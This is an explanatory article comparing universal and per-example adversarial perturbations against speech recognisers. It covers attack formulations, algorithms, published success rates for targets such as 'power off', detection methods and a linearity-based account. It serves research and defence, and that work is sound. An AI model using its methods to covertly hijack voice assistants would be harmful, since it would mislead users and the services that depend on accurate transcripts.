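# Why universal adversarial perturbations against speech recognition exist, and how they differ from per-example attacks

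## Speech recognisers and the two kinds of adversarial perturbation

A speech recogniser is a model that turns a recorded waveform into text. Voice assistants, captioning services and meeting tools depend on these models. Current recognisers are neural networks and share a weakness with the networks used for images. Someone with access to the network can compute a faint sound that makes the transcript wrong when mixed into a clear recording, while a human listener still hears the original words. The sound is called an adversarial perturbation, and the recording it is mixed into is the carrier utterance.

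A per-example perturbation is a sound computed for one carrier utterance, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each new utterance. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that causes errors on most utterances, including ones recorded after the attacker computed it. Most theories of adversarial examples were developed to explain per-example perturbations, mostly of images. Whether they also explain universal perturbations in speech depends on how recognisers work and what each attack has to achieve.

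### From waveform to text

At the usual sampling rate, a one-second recording is a list of 16,000 numbers, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Many recognisers first convert this list into a spectrogram. They measure the energy in, say, 80 frequency bands within a 25-millisecond window (400 samples), then move the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeat. The second of speech becomes about 100 frames of 80 numbers each. Older systems often compress each frame further into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short description of the shape of the spectrum.

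An encoder, the largest part of the network, then turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors, each of which can draw on a long stretch of the surrounding audio. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example. The model stacks frames in pairs, which reduces 100 frames per second to 50, and its first two layers each halve the rate again. The remaining layers work at 12.5 vectors per second, so the 16,000 samples in one second of audio become twelve or thirteen vectors. For each vector, the output layer assigns a probability to each of 16,384 symbols, most of them word fragments.

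All these steps are differentiable. An attacker who has the model can therefore calculate how a small change to each of the 16,000 samples would affect the output, and adjust them all at once to cause an error. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this for Mozilla's open recogniser DeepSpeech by carrying the gradient back through the network and the MFCC step to the raw waveform.

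The decoder must produce the text even though nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) classifies recognisers by how they deal with this.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every encoder vector one symbol, either a piece of text or a blank. Merging runs of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks yields the transcript. With ten vectors, the sequence s · · e e · e e · · (the dots are blanks) collapses to "see", and the blank in the middle keeps the double letter apart. Many sequences collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text is a sum over all of them:

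P(text | audio) = Σ over alignments of Π over t of P(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the encoder vector at time t and aₜ is the symbol assigned to it. The product makes the strong assumption that, given the encoder's output, the symbol at one time does not depend on the symbols at other times. A wrong letter early in a sentence therefore cannot affect how a CTC decoder predicts a later one, although a disturbance can still spread inside the encoder.

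An attention decoder writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a letter or a word fragment. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known early example. Before each token, the decoder computes a score for every encoder vector, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. That average and the text written so far determine the probabilities for the next token. The decoder stops when it emits an end-of-sentence token. The model learns from data to move the weights through the audio from left to right and to cover all of it, but the design does not enforce either. OpenAI's Whisper has a decoder of this type.

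The recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T) lies between the two. Graves (2012) proposed it in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* because CTC does not model how outputs depend on one another. One network processes the audio, a second processes the text written so far, and the two together give the probabilities for the next symbol. The decoder stays on the current frame when it outputs a letter and moves to the next frame when it outputs a blank. With seven frames, "see" takes ten steps, three for the letters and seven for the blanks. The decoder has to step through the whole recording in order, as CTC does, but each letter depends on the letters before it.

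All of these designs are still in use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain a public comparison of recognisers, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. Their count of 27 March 2026 has 32 open models with a transformer attention decoder, 26 with CTC, 8 with RNN-T or a close relative, and 12 with a large language model as decoder, which also writes token by token. The count includes some hybrid models twice. The token-by-token decoders have the lowest error rates, but CTC and the transducers are much faster.

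### What counts as a successful attack

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate is the same calculation on letters. Both can exceed 100% because extra words or letters in the transcript count as errors, as *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) explains under one of its graphs.

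An untargeted attack needs only a wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose in advance, such as "thank you" or no text at all. "Wrong" is a clear standard for an image classifier, since the label either changes or stays the same. It is a very weak standard for a transcript, because even a trivial misspelling counts. Carlini and Wagner give the example of "test sentence" transcribed as "test sentense", a useless error with a word error rate of 50% and a character error rate of about 8%.

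Papers on speech therefore define a successful attack in different ways, which makes their success rates (the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds) hard to compare. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) counts an untargeted attack as successful only if the character error rate exceeds 50%. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly.

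A perturbation also has to stay within a limit, because otherwise the problem is trivial and anyone can drown out the speech. The limit is usually on a norm, which measures the perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Relative loudness is more informative about what listeners hear. It is the peak level of the perturbation minus the peak level of the utterance, in decibels, so a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. If the utterance peaks at 12,000 and the perturbation at 300, the relative loudness is 20 · log₁₀(300 / 12,000), or about −32 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare a gap of 31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

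The same sound is at −20 dB when added to a softer recording that peaks at 3,000. A per-example attack can adapt to the recording, and Nafez and colleagues set their limit from each utterance's average power. A universal perturbation is a fixed sound whose level relative to the speech varies between recordings, so Neekhara and colleagues report its average relative loudness over the test recordings.

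A perturbation transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. Universality is success across different utterances, and a perturbation can have either property without the other.

### One utterance or all of them

Write ℓ(x, y) for the recogniser's loss, a number that is small when the model gives text y a high probability for audio x. Let y′ be the attacker's target and ξ the limit on size. The per-example attack solves, separately for each utterance x,

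minimise over r: ℓ(x + r, y′), with ‖r‖ ≤ ξ

and the universal attack solves, once for a whole distribution D of utterances,

minimise over v: the average over x in D of ℓ(x + v, y′), with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

An untargeted attack replaces y′ with the correct text and maximises the loss instead. Both problems have the same loss, target and limit, but r may change with x and v may not. One could write the universal problem as the per-example problem for every utterance at once, with the added condition that all the perturbations be equal.

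Requiring the attacker to use the same perturbation for every utterance can never help the attacker. Let v* be the best universal perturbation, and pick any utterance. Since v* obeys the size limit, it is one of the candidates in the per-example problem for that utterance, so the best candidate does at least as well as v*. Per-example attacks can also match or exceed the success rate of v*, because they can use v* wherever it succeeds. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, state the result for untargeted attacks on image models. They show that the highest average loss a single shared perturbation can cause is no greater than the average loss when the worst perturbation is chosen for each input.

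A toy example shows why a universal attack is less effective than a per-example one. Suppose there are two utterances and only two allowed sounds. Sound A causes a character error rate of 90% on the first utterance and 10% on the second, while sound B causes 20% and 80%. A per-example attacker uses A on the first and B on the second, and averages 85%. A universal attacker must use the same sound on both, and averages 50% with either one.

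The inequality compares the best possible perturbations under equal limits. Real attacks use approximate searches, so a good universal attack may well beat a poor per-example one in an experiment, and papers often use different limits for the two. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) call the universal attack a more constrained version of the per-instance one. They note that earlier universal perturbations on ImageNet photographs changed pixels by up to 10 brightness levels, while 2 levels are often enough to do considerable damage when each image gets its own perturbation.

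During the search, the constraint creates a conflict between utterances. Each utterance has its own gradient, the direction in which changing the perturbation most increases the loss on that utterance, and the universal attack follows the average of these gradients. Mummadi and colleagues describe the inputs as pulling the shared perturbation in different directions. For untargeted attacks, the usual classification loss is also a problem because it has no upper bound. An optimiser can raise the average loss by making the model extremely wrong on a few inputs and leaving the rest alone. Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss on each input to prevent this, as do Shafahi and colleagues.

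### The definition and the greedy algorithm

The formal definition comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require two things of a perturbation v:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from a distribution μ

Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, and δ is the share of inputs on which v may fail. With δ = 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of images. A perturbation is universal only relative to a distribution of inputs, so a sound that works on audiobooks might not work on telephone calls. The definition compares the output with the model's output on the clean input, which may already have been wrong.

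Their greedy algorithm for finding v starts from v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If the current v already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra push that takes the perturbed image across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes, and adds this push to v. If v then exceeds the limit ξ, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats the whole pass until v fools the desired share of the sample. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. A push that carries one image over its boundary may move an earlier image back across its own.

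*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) applied this scheme almost unchanged to sound classifiers that give one label per clip. Its central step fails for transcription, because a recogniser has decision boundaries at every frame and the smallest perturbation that crosses the nearest one may change only a single letter. This is the "sentense" problem again, since the algorithm would count the utterance as fooled and move on while the transcript was still readable.

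Neekhara and colleagues kept the outer loop and replaced this step. For each utterance, they search for an extra perturbation that raises the CTC loss of the original transcript, making that transcript as a whole improbable, with a penalty on the perturbation's size. The search takes small gradient steps until the character error rate passes 50%, and the algorithm then adds the result to v and clips the sum. The final perturbation also pushed the error rate past 50% on most recordings not used to compute it. Lu and colleagues dropped the greedy loop and minimised the summed loss directly, in batches of 1,024 utterances.

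### Added to the speech or placed before it

Both groups had to handle recordings of different lengths, a problem that fixed-size images do not pose. Neekhara and colleagues computed a perturbation of 150,000 samples, about nine seconds, and cut it off where the carrier ended. If the carrier was longer than the perturbation, they padded the perturbation with zeros, which left the rest of the speech unperturbed.

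So far the perturbation has been additive, sample on top of sample. Lu and colleagues also put it in front:

additive: [x₁ + v₁, x₂ + v₂, …, x_T + v_T]

prepended: [v₁, …, v_S, x₁, …, x_T]

A prepended perturbation leaves every sample of the speech intact. Adding four seconds of it to the one-second recording gives 80,000 samples, of which the last 16,000 are unchanged. It can do harm only through what the recogniser carries over from the first part of the audio to the rest. It also needs no alignment with the speech, which is why *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) uses it against live speech whose content and timing the attacker cannot know. The inequality between universal and per-example attacks also holds when both attacks prepend, but it does not apply to a comparison between a prepended universal perturbation and an additive per-example one.

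Nothing so far explains why universal perturbations exist. The inequality only limits how strong they can be, and it would hold even if they had no effect. The same additive perturbation falls on a vowel in one recording and on a pause in the next, and the recordings also differ in voice, sentence length and when the speech begins. If the harmful direction for each utterance depended only on that utterance, the gradients in the average would largely cancel, and the best shared sound would do little more than random noise of the same loudness. Neekhara and colleagues found that it does far more, which leaves open why one sound works on most utterances when they have so little in common.

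## How the two kinds of attack differ in measurements

To test whether the two attacks produce the same kind of sound, one can compute a perturbation on a single utterance and add it, unchanged, to other recordings. Lu and colleagues tried this on an attention model of the Listen, Attend and Spell type. They picked five utterances at random from the training part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, and for each one computed an additive perturbation that made the model output no text. They then added each perturbation to the recordings in LibriSpeech's two test sets, test-clean (2,620 recordings) and the harder test-other (2,939).

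On average, the transplanted sounds produced empty transcripts for 0.7% of recordings in test-clean and 2.7% in test-other. A universal perturbation with the same target on the same model did so for 99.4% and 99.7%. In test-clean, these rates correspond to about 18 and about 2,600 recordings.

Length does not explain why the transplanted sounds failed. Each was as long as the utterance it came from, and recordings in that part of LibriSpeech average 12.7 seconds (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026, *Hearing the Unspoken*), while the universal perturbation lasted only four seconds. Loudness may explain some of the failure. The universal perturbation was loud, peaking only about 7 dB below the speech's peak, and Lu and colleagues do not report the level of the five transplanted sounds. The criterion was also strict, since a transplanted sound that ruined a transcript without emptying it counted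 as a failure. A better test would have matched the levels and used more than five sounds.

The universal perturbation also solves the per-example problem for nearly every utterance, yet a search on one utterance did not find it. Presumably a great many sounds silence any given recording and only a few of them silence the rest, so a search on one recording is unlikely to find one of those few. A theory that explains why a recording has adversarial perturbations may therefore not explain why some of them work on nearly every recording.

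### What one fixed sound achieves

Neekhara and colleagues measured how often a quiet universal perturbation works on new recordings against Mozilla's pre-trained DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. They computed each perturbation on 5,000 short recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and tested it on a separate part of the collection. For their 50% threshold, they measured the character error rate against DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording, so mistakes that DeepSpeech makes on the clean recording do not count.

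| Limit on each sample | Average relative loudness | Success on the 5,000 recordings | Success on new recordings | Average character error rate on new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 57.5% | 56.1% | 64% |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 83.3% | 80.5% | 95% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.5% | 89.1% | 111% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 90.6% | 88.2% | 107% |

The universal perturbations work almost as well on new recordings as on the 5,000 used to compute them. The gap is at most three percentage points, so they are not simply fitted to those recordings. Raising the limit from 300 to 400 does not raise the success rate on new recordings, and the attack still fails on about one in ten.

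It is less clear how many recordings the attacker needs. Neekhara and colleagues varied the number at a limit of 200 and found that a fairly small set was enough for a good success rate. They report the same rate, 80.47%, for 1,000 recordings in their text and for 5,000 in their table. Either the success rate is flat between those two sizes or one of the figures is misplaced, so it is uncertain how much the other 4,000 recordings help.

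A control experiment replaced the perturbation with uniform random noise under the same limit on peak amplitude, and the noise succeeded far less often. This control has a small weakness, because two sounds with the same peak can have different amounts of energy. Uniform noise spreads its samples evenly between the limits, while an optimised perturbation may keep most of its samples close to them. If every sample were at a limit, the perturbation would carry three times the energy of the noise, an advantage of 4.8 dB.

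Xie and colleagues addressed this problem on a different CTC recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, by giving white noise and a universal perturbation the same energy. The noise changed the word error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points from its clean value of about 2%. The universal perturbation raised it to between 10% and 19%, depending on the test setting. The perturbation's effect therefore depends heavily on the shape of the sound and does not come from masking the speech.

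The effect also occurs in other models. When Lu and colleagues ran the untargeted universal attack on LibriSpeech, the word error rate reached at least 76% on all three of their models, one for each type of decoder. They caution that a high error rate does not guarantee that the meaning is gone. In one example, the attention model inserted a lot of nonsense but kept "himself", "better" and "anything else he said" from the original sentence.

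### Loudness and the choice of words

Carlini and Wagner also attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech with recordings from Common Voice, so their per-example results are the closest available comparison. They took 100 test recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. Every attack made the output match the chosen phrase letter for letter. The perturbations had an average relative loudness of −31 dB, and 95% of them were between −15 and −45 dB.

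Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation had an 89% success rate at −32 dB. This rate and the 100% for Carlini and Wagner's per-example attack measure very different outcomes. At about the same loudness, the per-example attacker chose every letter of the transcript, while the universal attacker only garbled it. To get this control, Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on one graphics card for a single perturbation, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once.

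They then tested the method's limits. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio, and they reached that rate with perturbations that had an average loudness of −18 dB. Making it output nothing was much easier and took less than −45 dB. With a loss function designed for the purpose, they lowered the average for ordinary phrases from −31 to −38 dB, but these quieter perturbations worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used a simple decoder that picks the most likely symbol at each step.

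Attackers can also choose the words that newer recognisers output. *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a 2022 paper on fooling OpenAI's Whisper, applied the same kind of attack to several Whisper models. The attack produced the exact target for 50% to 90% of sentences with very little noise.

A universal perturbation has much less freedom than a per-example one. For the easiest target, an empty transcript, the additive perturbation that Lu and colleagues computed for the attention model peaked at −7.7 dB on test-clean, compared with less than −45 dB for Carlini and Wagner's per-example attack, a factor of about 70 in amplitude. Universality probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the two groups attacked different models and Lu and colleagues didn't try to keep the sound quiet. On their CTC model, however, an additive perturbation that peaked 6 dB above the speech emptied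 only 3% of transcripts in test-clean, partly because a four-second sound leaves the rest of a longer recording untouched.

Longer phrases are harder still. Lu and colleagues compared targets on the attention model, where universal attacks work best, using four-second perturbations placed before the speech:

| Target | Relative loudness (test-clean) | Success on test-clean | Success on test-other |
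|---|---|---|---|
| No text | −30.9 dB | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| "thank you" | −23.5 dB | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | −11.3 dB | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| "to be or not to be" | −18.1 dB | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | not reported | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus | not reported | 0% | 0% |

The rarity and length of a target phrase both affect how hard the attack is. "Carpe diem" is only one character longer than "thank you", but its words are rare in an English recogniser's training data. It needed a perturbation 12 dB louder, and the attack still succeeded less often.

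The success rate drops too steeply with phrase length to be explained by independent errors on each word. If every word had the same independent chance of being transcribed correctly, a success rate of 67% for six words would imply about 51% for ten, but the measured rate is 1.6%. Limited volume is an unlikely cause, because the experiments allowed perturbations up to the full range of a 16-bit recording, and the one for "to be or not to be" stayed well below that limit. Either no four-second sound can impose ten words on most recordings, or gradient descent failed to find one, and the experiment does not show which.

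In a per-example attack, a longer target phrase needs only slightly more distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character adds about 0.1 dB, so the full line from *Hamlet*, which is 30 characters longer than "thank you", would need about 3 dB more. They offer a partial explanation: a recording already contains many speech sounds, and silencing a sound takes little distortion, so the attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. A universal attacker does not know which sounds the carrier will contain, so the perturbation has to supply the whole phrase.

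### Both attacks under one limit

All these comparisons are between separate experiments, which use different criteria for success. Even for untargeted attacks, the threshold varies. Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, set it at 40% of the characters, while Neekhara and colleagues set it at 50%.

The measures of loudness differ too. Relative loudness compares peaks, while many later papers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energies:

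SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the perturbation)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's energy. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) treats noise at 20 dB as not disturbing comprehension and noise at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible.

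Relative loudness and signal-to-noise ratio are not interchangeable, because the first compares peaks and the second compares average levels. Speech peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation may stay near its peak throughout. If the speech peaks 15 dB above its average level and the perturbation peaks only 3 dB above its own, a relative loudness of −32 dB corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

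Xie and colleagues ran both attacks on the same model with the same limit, which makes their baselines useful for comparison. They attacked wav2vec 2.0 on test-clean at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and confined every perturbation to a three-second window. For the universal attack, they computed one three-second sound by following the gradient over the whole training set. They then adjusted its volume for each test recording to meet the limit, so the sound was fixed except for its volume. For the per-example attack, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks the perturbation back to the limit whenever it grows too large.

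The tests covered twelve settings. Each began with one, two, three or four seconds of clean speech, and the window followed either immediately or after a delay of half a second or one second. Averaged over the four settings without a delay, the word error rate was 13.8% with the universal perturbation and 14.2% with the per-example attack. Taken at face value, this would mean that tailoring the sound to the recording gains the attacker almost nothing.

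The per-example results are not an upper limit on what a perturbation can achieve, although Xie and colleagues describe the per-example attack as a ceiling for gradient methods. Universal perturbations beat it in three of the twelve settings. In one, with the window 3.5 seconds into the recording, the universal perturbation reached 18.5% and the per-example attack only 12.7%. A per-example attacker could have used the same universal perturbation and reached 18.5%, so the per-example search must have stopped well short of the best perturbations.

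Forty gradient steps per recording is also few compared with the 100 that *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* used for the same type of attack. The three-second window limits the word error rates of both attacks. It contains about a quarter of the words in a twelve-second recording, so getting all of them wrong gives a word error rate of only about 25%, unless the attack also inserts words or causes errors outside the window. This limit will make the measured difference between the attacks smaller than the real one.

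Per-example attacks without such a window have caused far more errors with far less noise. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), projected gradient descent raised the word error rate of the recogniser DeepSpeech2 to 100% at 25 dB. The 2022 experiments on Whisper used the same method at 40 dB, with a hundredth of the noise energy that Xie and colleagues allowed, and added between 35 and 89 points to the word error rate, depending on the model. These results come from different recognisers, so they don't show what a stronger attack would have achieved on wav2vec 2.0, but 14% looks very low in comparison.

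Judging by Xie and colleagues' baselines, a universal perturbation can match a modest per-example search on untargeted errors, which is surprising because the perturbation isn't adapted to the words it covers. How much a thorough per-example search would gain under the same limit remains unmeasured.

### Part of a recording against the whole

The two attacks can also differ in how their effect is spread over time. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that transcribes the first half of a recording and then the whole recording. It counts the word errors between the first transcript and the first half of the second. For an ordinary recording, the two should agree.

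When DeepSpeech transcribes only the first half of a clean recording, the result nearly matches the start of its transcript of the whole recording. It transcribed one recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". Yang and colleagues then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment". DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of the attacked recording as "he goes cancer", so the perturbation produced its target phrase only when DeepSpeech processed the whole recording.

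Yang and colleagues scored the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more inconsistent than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The detector reached 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech.

Universal perturbations with a target phrase mostly pass this check. The evidence comes from four-second sounds computed against DeepSpeech2 to turn recordings of two to four seconds into one of five commands, such as "power off" or "use airplane mode". Each worked on more than 45% of new recordings of that length. (DeepSpeech2 is a CTC model, so Lu and colleagues generalized too far when they concluded that CTC models escape targeted universal attacks.) On the successful attacks, most of the same detector's AUC scores were below 0.75. The main exception was "power off", which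 it detected well when the recording was cut in half. The sounds kept the dependency even without speech, since DeepSpeech2 transcribed the first 60% of each one as the full command.

A follow-up experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that per-example and universal perturbations differ because of what each attack is required to do, rather than by nature. They changed the per-example attack so that the first half of the recording also had to produce the first half of the target. The AUC fell to 0.61 for a detector that cut the recording at the same point, but rose to 0.96 when the detector cut at two thirds. When the attack had to satisfy three cutting points together, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.67 at each of them, although a randomly chosen cut still gave 0.79.

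A per-example perturbation can largely keep the dependency at the points where the attacker requires it, but the ordinary attack doesn't require it anywhere. The universal attack does, as a side effect of using carriers of different lengths. The carriers lasted from two to four seconds, and the attacker cut the perturbation to the length of each one, so on the shortest carriers the first half of the perturbation had to produce the whole command. If this is the reason, a universal perturbation computed only on recordings of equal length should fail the check much more often, which would be easy to test.

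Tolerance of noise shows a similar contrast. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech made their targeted examples fail. Zong and colleagues measured this fragility on DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2 by moving each recording in small steps, both along the gradient of the loss and in a random direction at right angles to it, and tracking how the transcript changed. Slight changes to the audio greatly altered the transcripts of targeted per-example attacks but hardly affected those of correctly transcribed clean speech. Untargeted attacks were also sensitive, though apparently less so. A basic anomaly detector trained only on clean speech detected every targeted example.

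The universal commands for DeepSpeech2, by contrast, still worked after the addition of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1% of the maximum amplitude. This is consistent with how the attacker computes them. Each new carrier is a large and unpredictable disturbance to the perturbation, so a sound that still works with 150 different carriers should be little affected by faint noise. But these universal sounds were also louder than typical per-example perturbations, and loudness by itself increases robustness. Carlini and Wagner made a per-example perturbation withstand noise at −30 dB by letting it grow about 10 dB louder. Nobody has compared the two kinds at equal loudness, so it is unknown how much of the universal perturbation's robustness comes from its universality.

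## Local linearity: many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as others had speculated earlier. When a linear function has many inputs, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output.

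### The arithmetic of a linear score

Take a model that computes a single score from n audio samples and makes its decision by comparing the score with a threshold:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each sample by at most ε. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. The change is largest when every sample moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the best perturbation is η = ε·sign(w), and

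s(x + η) − s(x) = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn. The limit ε applies to each sample separately and stays the same as n grows, so the shift grows in proportion to n.

One second of audio has 16,000 samples. If they are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, every weight has size 0.1, and ε is 0.001, the perturbation shifts the score by 0.001 × 0.1 × 16,000 = 1.6. Its loudness relative to an utterance that peaks at 12,000 on the 16-bit scale is about −51 dB. If the sign of each perturbation sample is instead chosen at random, the perturbation is just as loud, but its contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.001 × 0.1 × √16,000, or about 0.013.

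Speech unrelated to the weights would typically contribute only about 1.3 to the score, even at a hundred times the perturbation's amplitude. A faint signal that matches the weights can outweigh a much louder one that does not, an effect Goodfellow and colleagues call "accidental steganography".

A recogniser is not linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the samples. Then

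ℓ(x + r, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g(x)·r

and the same reasoning gives r = ε·sign(g(x)) as the best untargeted perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation and one step, and most later attacks are multi-step versions of it, according to Ma (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this single step as evidence for their account, since a straight step should often miss if the loss bends sharply along the way. They tested it on handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits, and a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4%. These changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a change about the size of the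 smallest step in an 8-bit image fooled the classifier GoogLeNet.

### From one input to all of them

In a model that is linear everywhere, the shift w·η does not depend on x. The perturbation in the example raises the score by 1.6 whether it is added to a vowel or a pause, so linearity directly predicts that universal perturbations exist.

One restriction is that a fixed perturbation shifts a linear model's output in the same direction for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the single-step attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack added a pattern to one digit and subtracted the same pattern from the other. As a fixed perturbation, the pattern could cause errors on only one of the two digits, or about half of the test set. This matters less with many classes, because the attacker can push everything towards one class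 and cause an error on every input from the other classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations carry over from one clean example to another, because a perturbation's direction matters more than the input it is added to. They did not test this, since their attacks computed a new perturbation for each image. The conclusion also does not follow for a network that is only locally linear, because the gradient g(x) can differ from one input to the next.

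*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) describes a common measure of local linearity, which compares the gradient at an input with the gradient at the same input plus a little random noise. The measure doesn't compare gradients between different inputs, so a recogniser could score perfectly around each of two utterances even if their gradients had nothing in common.

Suppose that K utterances have gradients of equal size at every sample, with signs that are independent between utterances. Under the linear approximation, the best shared perturbation follows the majority sign at each sample. With three utterances, each one agrees with the majority at three quarters of the samples and disagrees at one quarter, so it keeps half of the effect. For larger K, the share that each utterance keeps is about

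√(2 / (πK))

With 100 utterances this is 8%, and the shift falls from 1.6 to about 0.13. With 5,000, the number Neekhara and colleagues used for their universal perturbation, it is 1.1% and the shift is 0.018, hardly more than the 0.013 from random noise. On a new utterance, whose signs are independent of all the others, the perturbation would do no better than noise.

Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation worked almost as well on new recordings as on the original 5,000. So either the gradients of different utterances are partly similar, or the perturbation works through effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

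A universal perturbation could be useful even if the gradients of different utterances agreed only slightly. If every utterance's gradient matched a common pattern of signs at 55% of the samples, where chance would give 50%, a perturbation following that pattern would keep 10% of the full effect on every utterance, including new ones. In the example, this is a shift of 0.16, about twelve times the typical shift from noise. Local linearity explains why the small changes add up, but the agreement between gradients must have another source, such as the data or the design of the network.

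### Universal perturbations from first-order approximations

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations for image classifiers from linear approximations alone. Let f(x) be the output of one hidden layer and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. For a small perturbation v,

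f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

They looked for the v that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

maximise over v: the sum over images xⱼ of ‖J(xⱼ)v‖^q, with every pixel change within the limit

The norm inside the sum is the q-norm, usually with q = 10. This is equivalent to stacking the Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding the vector that the matrix stretches most. Storing the matrix for 64 images could take about 30 terabytes, so they computed only its products with vectors. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary vector, then repeatedly multiplies and rescales it until it converges.

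They computed all their main perturbations from the same 64 images, allowed each pixel to change by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, and tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The best perturbation for each network changed the predicted label of 52% of the photographs on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. In their comparison, the greedy algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached about 20% from 128 images, and they estimated that it needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

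The method uses only derivatives at a few clean images, without labels or a search for a decision boundary, yet the resulting perturbation fools a classifier on about half of the photographs. Image classifiers must therefore be sensitive to the same directions on most inputs.

The method also requires less agreement between inputs than the calculation with K utterances, because ‖J(x)v‖ is just as large when v moves the hidden features in opposite directions for two images as when it moves them in the same direction. A large ‖J(x)v‖ may be enough for an untargeted attack on a model with many possible outputs, since a large enough disturbance in almost any direction is likely to produce an error.

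The linear prediction explains less about how well each perturbation works. The stretching factor, or singular value, measures how far a perturbation should move a layer's output. On VGG-19, the perturbation for a layer with a value of 785 fooled the network on 60% of photographs, while one for a layer with a value of 3,064 fooled it on 52%. This comparison is rough because layers differ in scale. Khrulkov and Oseledets also report that networks with larger values are generally easier to fool, but VGG-16 has a lower best fooling rate than VGG-19 despite having the larger value at all four layers they list for both networks.

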